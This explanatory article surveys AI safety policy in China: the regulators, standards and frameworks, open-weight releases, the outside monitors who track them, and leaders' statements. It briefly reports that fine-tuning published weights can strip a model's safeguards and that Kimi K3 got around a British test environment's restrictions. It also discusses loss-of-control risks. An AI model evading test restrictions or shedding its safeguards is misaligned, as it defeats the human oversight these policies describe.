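# AI safety in China: policy, standards and company commitments as tracked by outside monitors

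## What AI safety means in Chinese policy and who is responsible for it

Responsibility for AI safety in China falls to Communist Party leaders, ministries, standards committees, state-backed laboratories and the companies that build the models. Since 2023 they have published many rules, technical documents and promises about AI risks, most of them in Chinese. Much of what the rest of the world knows about this work comes from outside monitors. These are organisations and analysts, independent of the Chinese state and the developers, who collect and translate the documents, count what companies disclose and run their own tests on the models.

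### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers distinguish. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to the people and things around it, even without an attacker, as when a driverless car's software fails to detect a pedestrian. Security concerns the harm that hostile people may do to a system, as when someone breaks into the car's software updates and changes how it detects objects. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, signalling a turn towards national security and crime, but the two names would usually be translated the same way in Chinese.

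In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University uses the British example to argue that the overlap causes practical harm. Reviewers who read that a car has an "*anquan* problem" may check its hazard analysis and never ask who could tamper with its software. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to write *anbao* (安保), already used for the protection of people and premises, whenever they mean security. The proposal would not rename laws or national standards, so the ambiguity in official documents would remain.

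Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security". The phrase 人工智能安全, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan*", is in the title of a national framework from September 2024 whose English name is "AI Safety Governance Framework". A Chinese think tank's white paper has the same phrase in its title, but DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), a translation published at Stanford University, uses "Security". Ding, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, uses both words, separated by a slash. None of these translations is wrong, but readers can't tell much from an English title about which risks a document covers and have to read the list of risks inside.

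### What the word covers

Those lists mix three quite different worries: political content, the everyday harms of products and data, and frontier risk.

Chinese AI safety policy gives political content the most prominent place. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, points out that a national standard for generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, lists 31 risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" first. These include undermining national unity, endangering national security and promoting extremism. The political emphasis predates chatbots. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, cites the analyst Matt Sheehan on the Party's stock phrase that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In Sheehan's reading, the phrase historically referred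 mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and much less to whether the systems worked safely. Critics dispute that censorship should count as safety at all.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the 2024 predecessor of the same standard and singled out algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as risks that are widely recognized internationally.

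Frontier risk means possible severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It includes serious cyber, biological or chemical misuse, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Chinese rule-makers took up these risks late. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng said regulators had until then concentrated on social stability and data security. The national standard's 2024 forerunner advised providers to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification and weapons misuse, but it contained no concrete tests for any of them, and the standard's first draft, in May 2024, dropped the passage.

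The September 2024 framework then discussed frontier risks at length. Its second version, a year later, added a system for grading risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls that version the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported on a third version in September 2026. Official guidance thus covered frontier risks well before they were included in the tests that companies run to get a product approved.

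Chinese test suites can combine political and security checks in a single category. FlagEval, a platform on which the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compares models, has a section for "Safety and values". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that this section checks for content that "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), as well as for help with cyberattacks and disclosure of private information. A model could score well in such a section largely by being politically careful, so the overall score would not show how much it helps hackers.

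### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to being the country's AI regulator. It polices online content, leads on the binding AI rules and runs filing, the procedure in which a provider submits a generative AI service, with a safety self-assessment, before offering it to the public. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says the CAC would probably make the decision if Chinese authorities blocked a model on safety grounds. Its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society, which helps explain why political content ranks so high among safety concerns.

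Two ministries focus on AI development. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and plays a large part in technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and steers innovation policy, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings, including the 2025 Paris summit. The ministry also helps set export rules. In October 2026, it and the Ministry of Commerce issued a draft list of technologies whose export the state would ban or restrict, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

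TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the detailed writing, and produced both the generative AI standard and the AI Safety Governance Framework. The CAC relies on it heavily. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC, after issuing its rules on generative AI, was in no hurry to issue new binding law and instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates of the framework. Regulated companies also take part in the drafting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a study of the framework's second version, found that the document acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors.

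The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT that has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. Companies have a commercial reason to take part in the tests, since they can show customers a good score. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and universities. Seventeen companies signed joint safety commitments through the AIIA in December 2024. The Chinese title of that pledge uses the single word *anquan* where the English version has "safety and security".

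Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, builds safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and runs the widely used evaluation platform OpenCompass. In July 2025, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The same few institutions often sit on one another's committees. For example, the laboratory's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and CAICT holds a vice-chair position, according to AI Safety in China.

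Both also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its main function is to represent China abroad. Its Chinese name is more modest than the English one, translating roughly as "China research network for AI development and safety" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it puts development first. CnAISDA is in fact a network. Several member institutions test models, but the association itself does not.

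Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in China, and finds a similar one in Washington. Institutes such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory know how to test a model but cannot stop its release. The CAC can refuse to clear a service and can borrow expertise, for example from the national cyber emergency response centre, but it does not specialise in evaluating frontier models. Other bodies, including the police and state security ministries, the economic planning commission and the army, are also responsible for parts of AI safety. As of June 2026, none of these bodies had both specialist knowledge of frontier risk and authority over all these fields.

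### From binding law to voluntary promises

Party decisions rank above every legal instrument. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the leadership's long-term direction, resolved to institute oversight systems for AI safety. Ng regarded this as one of the strongest public signals of concern from the top leadership. Such a resolution sets priorities for ministries and affects companies later, through one of the forms below.

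| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Binding | AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative measures | Mostly the CAC, often with other ministries | Binding | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and AI companions |
| National standards | The national standards body, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | Mostly voluntary in form | The standard for generative AI services |
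| Technical documents and frameworks | TC260 | Voluntary | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Company commitments | Companies, through the AIIA | Voluntary | The pledge of December 2024 |

China has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and scholars have written several drafts, but by 2024 a senior official of the legislature was suggesting a preference for using existing rules flexibly and running local trials. AI Safety in China noted that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no new legal requirements. Most binding rules are therefore in administrative measures, the level below national laws. A recent example is the ban on AI partners for minors, covered in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

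A voluntary standard can still bind companies in practice. The measures require a provider to assess the safety of its own service, but they largely leave TC260 to specify how, including a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that the provider must refresh at least once a month. A company that wants the CAC to accept its filing therefore has a strong reason to follow TC260's standard.

Ng saw this as a possible route to frontier safety as well. If regulators began to worry about biological weapons, they could ask for a test of that risk in the self-assessment, without a new law. However, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the final standard, includes a warning that the stricter existing provisions may be hard to enforce because competition in the industry is fierce and models are replaced quickly.

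### The developers and their open models

Most of what follows concerns nine developers. Four are large internet companies: Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), ByteDance (owner of TikTok and maker of the Doubao models), Tencent and Baidu. The other five are younger firms that specialise in AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun.

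Most Chinese developers release models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. In a closed release, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, a connection for other software. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, study it and modify it, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face.

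Not all Chinese companies release their models' weights, and some have changed their approach. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that ByteDance keeps Doubao closed and that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. They also note that Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024 but opened up after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

Developers have less control over a model's safety after release if they publish its weights. The operator of a closed model can screen requests, cut off a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Published weights can't be recalled, and once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they have gone. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that this can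 be used to bypass its built-in safeguards. China's filing procedure does little to address these risks because it applies to services for the public in China, not to copies on servers in other countries.

Some of the behaviour a developer trains into a model remains when someone else runs it. The China Media Project asked DeepSeek's R1 about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes through a third-party provider, OpenRouter, and still got a stock reply about the government's work for ethnic minorities. But anyone who has the weights can try to train such behaviour out, whether it is reciting official policy or refusing to help build a weapon.

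An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that the size of the most advanced models reduces the risk to China's national security. Few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about hostile states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who may need only a smaller model or a rented server, and it doesn't address harm outside China.

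Chinese officials have so far allowed open model releases to continue. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers: filing for basic models, security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. Part of this idea appeared in a government draft on October 16, when the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

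AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of controlled models on servers abroad but exempts access through apps and APIs. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, so models now in circulation would remain available. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, within a week, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

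## Who monitors Chinese AI safety and how they work

The Ministry of Commerce released draft export controls in October 2026. Within two weeks, Concordia AI published an English analysis of them and wrote in the headline that the rules did not mean the end of open-weight models. Most people abroad who follow Chinese AI safety depend on a small number of writers for this kind of analysis.

Some outside monitors are trackers, who follow events from week to week, and others are translators, who put selected documents into English. Policy institutes write longer studies of one institution or problem. Graders score companies on what they publish, and testers run the models themselves. Anyone who reads Chinese can check a translation against the original, and a patient reader could repeat a grader's count. A tracker's judgement about which documents matter is much harder to check, although it determines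 what foreign readers hear about.

### The "State of AI Safety in China" reports

Concordia, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, does most of these jobs. It publishes a series of long reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition came out in October 2023, when the organisation still called itself Concordia Consulting, and ran to about 160 pages. It covered domestic regulation, international diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion, the developers' own policies and public opinion. Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field. A forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reproduces the executive summary.

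They concluded that Chinese officials had strong regulatory tools but were not yet using them against frontier risks, and that developers were largely passive. Companies had been publishing general ethics principles since 2018, but the tests they disclosed mostly concerned truthfulness and toxic content. Experts had paid more attention to the risks of advanced AI. A few had worried about them since 2016, and the subject became common at major Chinese AI conferences in 2023.

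Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, kept the six areas but defined their subject more narrowly. They adopted the scope of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which focused on highly capable general-purpose models and on narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. This excluded game-playing programs like AlphaGo and general models at the level of GPT-3. They also left out lethal autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call security, including the protection of model weights, data and buildings. They still covered security problems that could turn a capable model into a source of severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Where a Chinese text used *anquan* and the context didn't show whether it meant safety or security, they wrote "AI safety/security".

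The series sorts policy documents by their force, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards, as Ng explained in the 2024 talk. The 2024 edition has a stricter filter for research, counting only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied a frontier model, usually a large general model or one built for science. It identified the leading research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, since those people had probably guided the work. A group made the list if one of its members was among those names on at least three papers in about a year.

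Under this rule, the number of key groups fell from 13 to 11, even though the number of papers per month had more than doubled. Zhou, Ng and Tse removed five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

Concordia's assessment of Chinese research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, changed for a similar reason. In 2023 it wrote that several Chinese researchers had explored the topic extensively, particularly in computer vision. In 2024 it described such research as relatively lacking. The new filter excluded work on smaller models, which made up much of the Chinese research, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had lost interest. Differences between editions can reflect a change in definition rather than a change in the field.

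The authors also tried to judge quality. They inferred that safety work was likely to be good in eight of the 11 groups, because a senior safety researcher in each had won or been in the running for a best-paper award at a top conference, or had a place in a Stanford ranking of highly cited scientists. This is weak evidence, since someone can win a prize for work on computer vision and then do poor work on safety. The authors called the measures incomplete and lagging, and told readers to look at the papers.

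Concordia changed some of its judgements as events unfolded. In 2023 it stressed that cooperation with China depended on finding the right forum, ideally at the United Nations. By spring 2024 China had signed the joint declaration from the British summit and agreed to talks on AI with the United States, and Concordia saw the major powers' views increasingly converging. It was less impressed by the companies, because three more developers had described how they made their models safe but had apparently done little about frontier risks.

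The polls were so poor that they added almost nothing to what was known about public opinion. The only relevant new poll, by the state-backed news outlet The Paper, found that 63% of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. However, more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it wasn't clear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

Concordia published a third edition in 2025 and a fourth on 14 July 2026. The 2024 edition was a 107-slide deck with running databases of governance documents, papers and research groups, and the newest has an interactive companion website. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia now lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The total is up from 11, but the increase measures growth in the field only if Concordia kept the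 three-paper rule.

### Background, content, implications

Between editions, Concordia reports news in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In spring 2024 the newsletter came out every two weeks and had a little over 700 subscribers. A year later Concordia was trying to get back to a monthly schedule, and in September and October 2026 it was again publishing a brief roughly every two weeks.

Many items have the same three parts. Under "background", the writers explain who issued a document and where it fits. Under "content" they summarise it, and under "implications" they give their own reading. For example, when AI Safety in China covered the new rules on AI companions, it reported the ban on virtual partners for minors under "content" and cited the relevant article by number. Under "implications", the writers added that regulators had dropped requirements that companies would have struggled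 to meet at scale, strengthened child protection, and still encouraged companion services in principle. This format makes it easier than in an ordinary news story to accept the summary but reject the interpretation.

The newsletter is particularly useful on what official documents leave out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that a government white paper on arms control raised the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, but did not address AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks. The same issue covered a safety report in which a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

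Concordia AI is similarly careful when reporting on legislation. In May 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, and the national legislature both mentioned AI in their plans for the year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported that the plans did not prioritise an AI law, though it remained on the agenda.

### Other trackers and translators

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about AI in the roughly weekly newsletter ChinAI. Readers vote on what Ding should translate, and they chose CAICT's report on AI safety and security by a large margin, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. Ding translated the first half of a slide version and asked for volunteers to help with the full text. Subscribers pay if they can afford to, and all of them get the same issues.

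Ding also checks the documents for errors. The CAICT authors described a game between DeepSeek and ChatGPT as Chinese chess, but Ding pointed out that it was probably ordinary chess. More importantly, Ding follows up on old announcements. When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks, only CAICT's was still getting regular updates, and their scope was shrinking. The first version, in April 2024, covered topics such as power-seeking by models, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Few monitors do this kind of follow-up. Without it, people can go on citing a benchmark as evidence of Chinese safety testing long after its owners have stopped maintaining it.

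The *China AI Bulletin* comes out every two weeks and, like Concordia's newsletter, draws on Chinese sources such as government filings, standards and company releases. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* lists five subjects: new models, technical safety papers, international governance, domestic governance, and export controls and economic policy. The bulletin therefore covers chips and trade more regularly than a publication devoted to safety would.

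Sofia Yablonskaya, a lawyer who studied in Chinese at Fudan University in Shanghai, began a monthly review of regulation in 2026. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) covers mid-September to 25 October. In it, Yablonskaya uses the Supreme People's Court's official commentary on its AI opinion to explain how a provider's duty of care grows as its system becomes more autonomous, a level of legal detail that general newsletters rarely offer.

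### Institutes, graders and testers

Policy institutes publish less often but in more depth. The Carnegie Endowment studied CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, because it thought the body might be important and found little public reporting on it. For its October 2024 survey, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, looked for Chinese organisations doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes. This led it to Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose stated focus is not safety and which a search for bodies with "safety" in their name would have missed. However, the method describes Chinese institutions in foreign terms and could overlook work that has no British or American equivalent.

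The China Media Project pays more attention to the Party's language and political aims. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), it disagreed with Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative and had seen "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. The project argued that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

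Both may be right, because developers in the two countries can agree that a model shouldn't help someone build a weapon, while the Chinese ones also have to enforce censorship. The disagreement is over how much that agreement matters if the Party decides what else "safe" means.

Monitors that grade companies rely less on interpretation because their work is mostly counting. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, searched for published safety results for 857 models from the nine main Chinese developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match results to a particular model for only 31 of them.

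Testers can find out things that companies have not disclosed. Open weights make this easier, since testers don't need the developer's permission. Concordia also runs a testing platform that repeatedly measures the risks of leading models.

### Money, access and policy aims

Concordia has an insider's knowledge of the Chinese field, and its involvement there is also the main reason to question its independence. In a 2024 conflict-of-interest note, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that no government or political group funds Concordia or is affiliated with it. But it advises on policy in China and had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The three said none of this business was related to the report. The note doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any are among the developers the report discusses.

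Concordia has other close ties. It wrote a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek has paid it for a safety assessment. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), sits on the safety committee of the AIIA, the industry alliance, and serves as an expert for the think tank of an official science association, according to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*.

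Concordia therefore often reports on events in which it takes part. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC covered the conference and promised a separate account of the forum Concordia had hosted there. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) came out late partly because the staff had been busy at the Paris summit, which was also one of the issue's main stories. More awkwardly, the 2024 report judged one AIIA committee to be the alliance's most active on frontier safety. That may well be right, but it wasn't a neutral judgment, because Concordia had become the committee's deputy chief expert, as the report mentioned in its closing pages.

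Even so, the 2024 report called companies' internal governance "largely a black box" and said that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacked concrete safety measures.

Concordia's omissions are harder to judge. Its 2024 scope excludes military AI, and its focus on frontier risk leaves little room for political censorship. Both subjects are sensitive for an organisation in Beijing, though there is also an innocent explanation, which is that Concordia took its focus from the British summit. Someone who read only Concordia could still underestimate how much of Chinese AI safety is about politics, and the China Media Project is a useful corrective.

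A monitor in China with no corporate clients may not be a realistic alternative. EconoTimes reports that Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and that money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. It also cites an October 2026 essay by Nick Corvino, who argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and that commercial safety firms depend on paying customers.

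American monitors don't depend on the goodwill of Chinese officials, but many work for institutions with policy aims. The House of Representatives, for example, has a select committee on "strategic competition" with the Chinese Communist Party. In 2025 it published a report that presented DeepSeek as a tool for spying and for evading American export controls. The committee has members from both parties, which offers some protection against partisanship, but none of them has the job of presenting China's side.

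*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, opens with the judgement that advanced Chinese AI poses a serious and growing threat to US national security. The Center names its donors on its website every year and promises to do only genuine research when it takes foreign money. These practices are good protection against hidden influence, but they have less effect on which questions researchers choose. Researchers who set out to assess a threat will probably look harder for dangerous capabilities than for effective safeguards.

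Other monitors lean towards cooperation. The Safe AI Forum, the American nonprofit behind the *China AI Bulletin*, exists to help countries work together on extreme AI risks. It says the views in the bulletin belong to the individual authors. Carnegie's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Singer and Munga (2026), carries a similar notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy. Yablonskaya, head of legal at an AI company, also writes in a personal capacity. Readers can learn from such notices whose opinion they are getting, but not who pays for the work or what the funders hope for.

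Findings deserve more confidence when monitors with different interests reach them by different methods. Concordia, which works with Chinese companies, read their documents in 2024 and complained that little of their safety work was visible. SemiAnalysis, an American firm, counted their disclosures in 2026 and found very few. With such different monitors, it is hard to attribute both results to bias.

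### Limits they share

All the monitors apart from the testers depend on what Chinese institutions choose to publish. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models it covered, but the companies could have tested many of them privately. Official bodies can also be opaque. When CnAISDA appeared, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* could not establish from public information who would lead it or how it would operate. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models but, according to ChinAI, published most of the results without naming the models. Shanghai's local government set up an AI safety laboratory in July 2024, but Concordia AI's review of that year reported no further news of the laboratory's work.

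Public documents can sometimes support a company's claims about its internal work, but usually only weakly. An executive at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, said in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou, Ng and Tse couldn't verify this, but they found that every lead author of a new international standard on testing the security of language models came from Ant, and took this as partial support. It suggests that Ant had people working seriously on the subject, but doesn't show what share of the technical staff they made up.

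Translation narrows the evidence further. Readers who rely on English see the documents that Ding's subscribers voted for or that an institute needed for a study, often only in part. A striking essay is more likely to be translated than a dull technical standard, even though the standard may matter more to Chinese companies. Chinese web pages also move or disappear, and then nobody can check quotations from them. Careful researchers therefore save a copy with an archiving service such as Perma.cc and cite it beside the original link, although this doesn't work for every page.

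Finally, the monitors repeat one another. Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count and China Economic Review then summarised Reuters, so a reader could easily find three articles based on one spreadsheet. Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on its first report, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, and Ding recommended the report in ChinAI.

The same people also contribute to several organisations and publications. Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues (2026) list Ng in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Carnegie's Singer also contributed. Zhou writes for both Concordia and DigiChina, according to DigiChina's profile *Jason Zhou*. Tse is an affiliate of the research organisation GovAI, which Yablonskaya will join as a fellow in 2027. This overlap is natural in a field where few people know both the language and the technology.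 But when several English publications agree about a Chinese document, it is worth checking how many of their authors have read it.

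## Statements by leaders, ministries and diplomats

Chinese officials often talk about AI safety, mostly in the same few phrases: development and safety go together, every country should benefit, and humans must stay in control. Monitors learn little from counting these phrases, so they look at how senior the speaker is, whether any of the wording is new, whether the text assigns a task to a particular agency, and whether action follows.

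### How monitors read a speech

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is the country's top science and technology official and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, which leads the Party. Much of the speech was familiar, including a comparison of safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. But Ding also called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable danger that people neglect. Concordia AI noted that this phrase and "disorderly competition" were both new in this context. It added that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that in finance such warnings had tended to accompany concrete government action.

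The comparison with finance is suggestive, but it is harder to say what action the label should lead to here. Chinese regulators can tell a Chinese bank to lend less, while no Chinese agency can regulate competition between countries.

China has sent increasingly senior officials to major AI events since 2023. A vice minister attended the British AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that year, and a vice premier attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as Xi Jinping's "special representative". Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC, China's flagship AI event, in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. Nobody of his rank had attended before 2024. Xi spoke there in July 2026. The message has changed much less, and Concordia AI found Li's 2025 remarks very similar to those of the year before. The higher rank doesn't necessarily show more concern about safety, because a leader's presence also honours the whole event,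 and companies and foreign ministers come to WAIC for many other reasons.

Official summaries, known as readouts, omit details. The government did not publish Li's 2025 speech in full, and Concordia staff who were in the hall reported that Li had gone deeper into some topics than the summary suggested. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that people may lose control of AI, met Shanghai's Party secretary and a vice minister of science around the time of the same conference. The readouts mention that they discussed safety but not which risks. Concordia thought loss of control had probably come up, because Hinton often talked about it in public. That guess is reasonable, but it does not show whether the officials agreed with him.

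### From the Third Plenum to the emergency plan

The main domestic text is still the Third Plenum resolution of July 2024, which called for AI safety oversight. In December 2024, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years", citing its inclusion in the resolution.

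On 25 February 2025 the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005, and listed AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. On 28 February the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public security. Xi treated AI safety as part of national security, and the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention and food and drug safety, fields in which the state tries to act before harm occurs. Concordia AI saw the plenum's directive being steadily integrated into security planning, but was still waiting for detailed measures on frontier risks.

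The annual meeting of the legislature a week later was much less encouraging. The premier's Government Work Report, which sets priorities for the year, added references to large models and to AI in robots but did not address AI safety. An official who helped draft it discussed safety at a press conference, but in connection with international governance. The economic planning commission's report included its first explicit mention of building safety and ethics into AI research and applications, a small sign that the subject had spread beyond the usual regulators.

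In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI, and Xi called that month for emergency management to cover the technology. Three months later, Zheng warned a WAIC audience that AI systems that direct their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Outsiders do not know whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

The standards committee TC260 responded to Xi's call within five months. Its guide, published in September 2025, sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity and has companies report significant ones to regulators. AI Safety in China linked the guide to Xi's call. The guide covers illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks, which the committee already knew how to handle, but not loss of control. Its example of the most severe level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

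### Chemicals, and a medium-to-low priority

Two documents from November 2025 show how much the interpretation of an official text depends on who wrote it and for whom.

The State Council Information Office, which speaks for the central government, released an arms control white paper on 27 November. Concordia AI believed it was the first policy document at that level to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The paper calls those risks "increasingly prominent" but mentions no dangers from AI in its chapters on nuclear, biological and cyber matters.

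Concordia suggested that the white paper may focus on chemical weapons because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Other Chinese government bodies have raised AI's biological and nuclear risks. The white paper also calls for human control over weapon systems and repeats a promise to avoid an AI arms race. Because it is written partly for other governments, it is a poor guide to which risks Chinese agencies are working on.

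Three days earlier, CAICT published the other document, a 58-page report that ranks loss of control as a "medium-low" priority. CAICT judged each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind it. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are fairly mild but already common. It ranked loss of control lower because it rated the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low, though it rated the severity very high.

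The result follows almost automatically from the method, because two of the three criteria lower the ranking of any danger that has yet to appear. Even a threat to human survival would be unlikely to reach the top of the list. A "medium-low" rating is therefore compatible with taking the risk seriously, and CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the method puts off most of the work until the danger is likely, when there may not be enough time to do it.

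The low estimate of likelihood may also be out of date. In August 2026, nine months after the report, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. CAICT would have to include this sort of evidence in its formula if it repeated the exercise, although the incident was far from an AI takeover.

CAICT's report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about AI misuse in those fields at WAIC in July. Concordia called the omission surprising. The report appeared with a set of security tests on coding models, and CAICT had clearly focused on cyber misuse. A warning from the head of an institute is therefore weak evidence of what its staff are doing, even at an institute as central to AI testing as CAICT.

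### Human control in 2026

The most specific official language of 2026 concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. In May the CAC issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers have to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

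"Operational" loss of control covers ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong customer records, and does not require a system that seeks power. A regulator was asking developers to build in the ability to interrupt a running system, which would also be useful if a system did seek power.

At WAIC in July, Xi said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's risks, both those intrinsic to the technology and those that derive from it, and that AI should "always remain under human control". On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos as American models that might endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to The Straits Times. Chen called for stronger AI security in all areas.

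Both statements are about *anquan*, but they would lead officials to act differently. Xi's phrase is about keeping control of a technology, whoever makes it, while Chen was worried about a foreign power's tools. An official following Chen would harden power grids and telephone networks against attack, and might also want Chinese developers to catch up with the American models as fast as possible.

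### From Bletchley to a Chinese-led organisation

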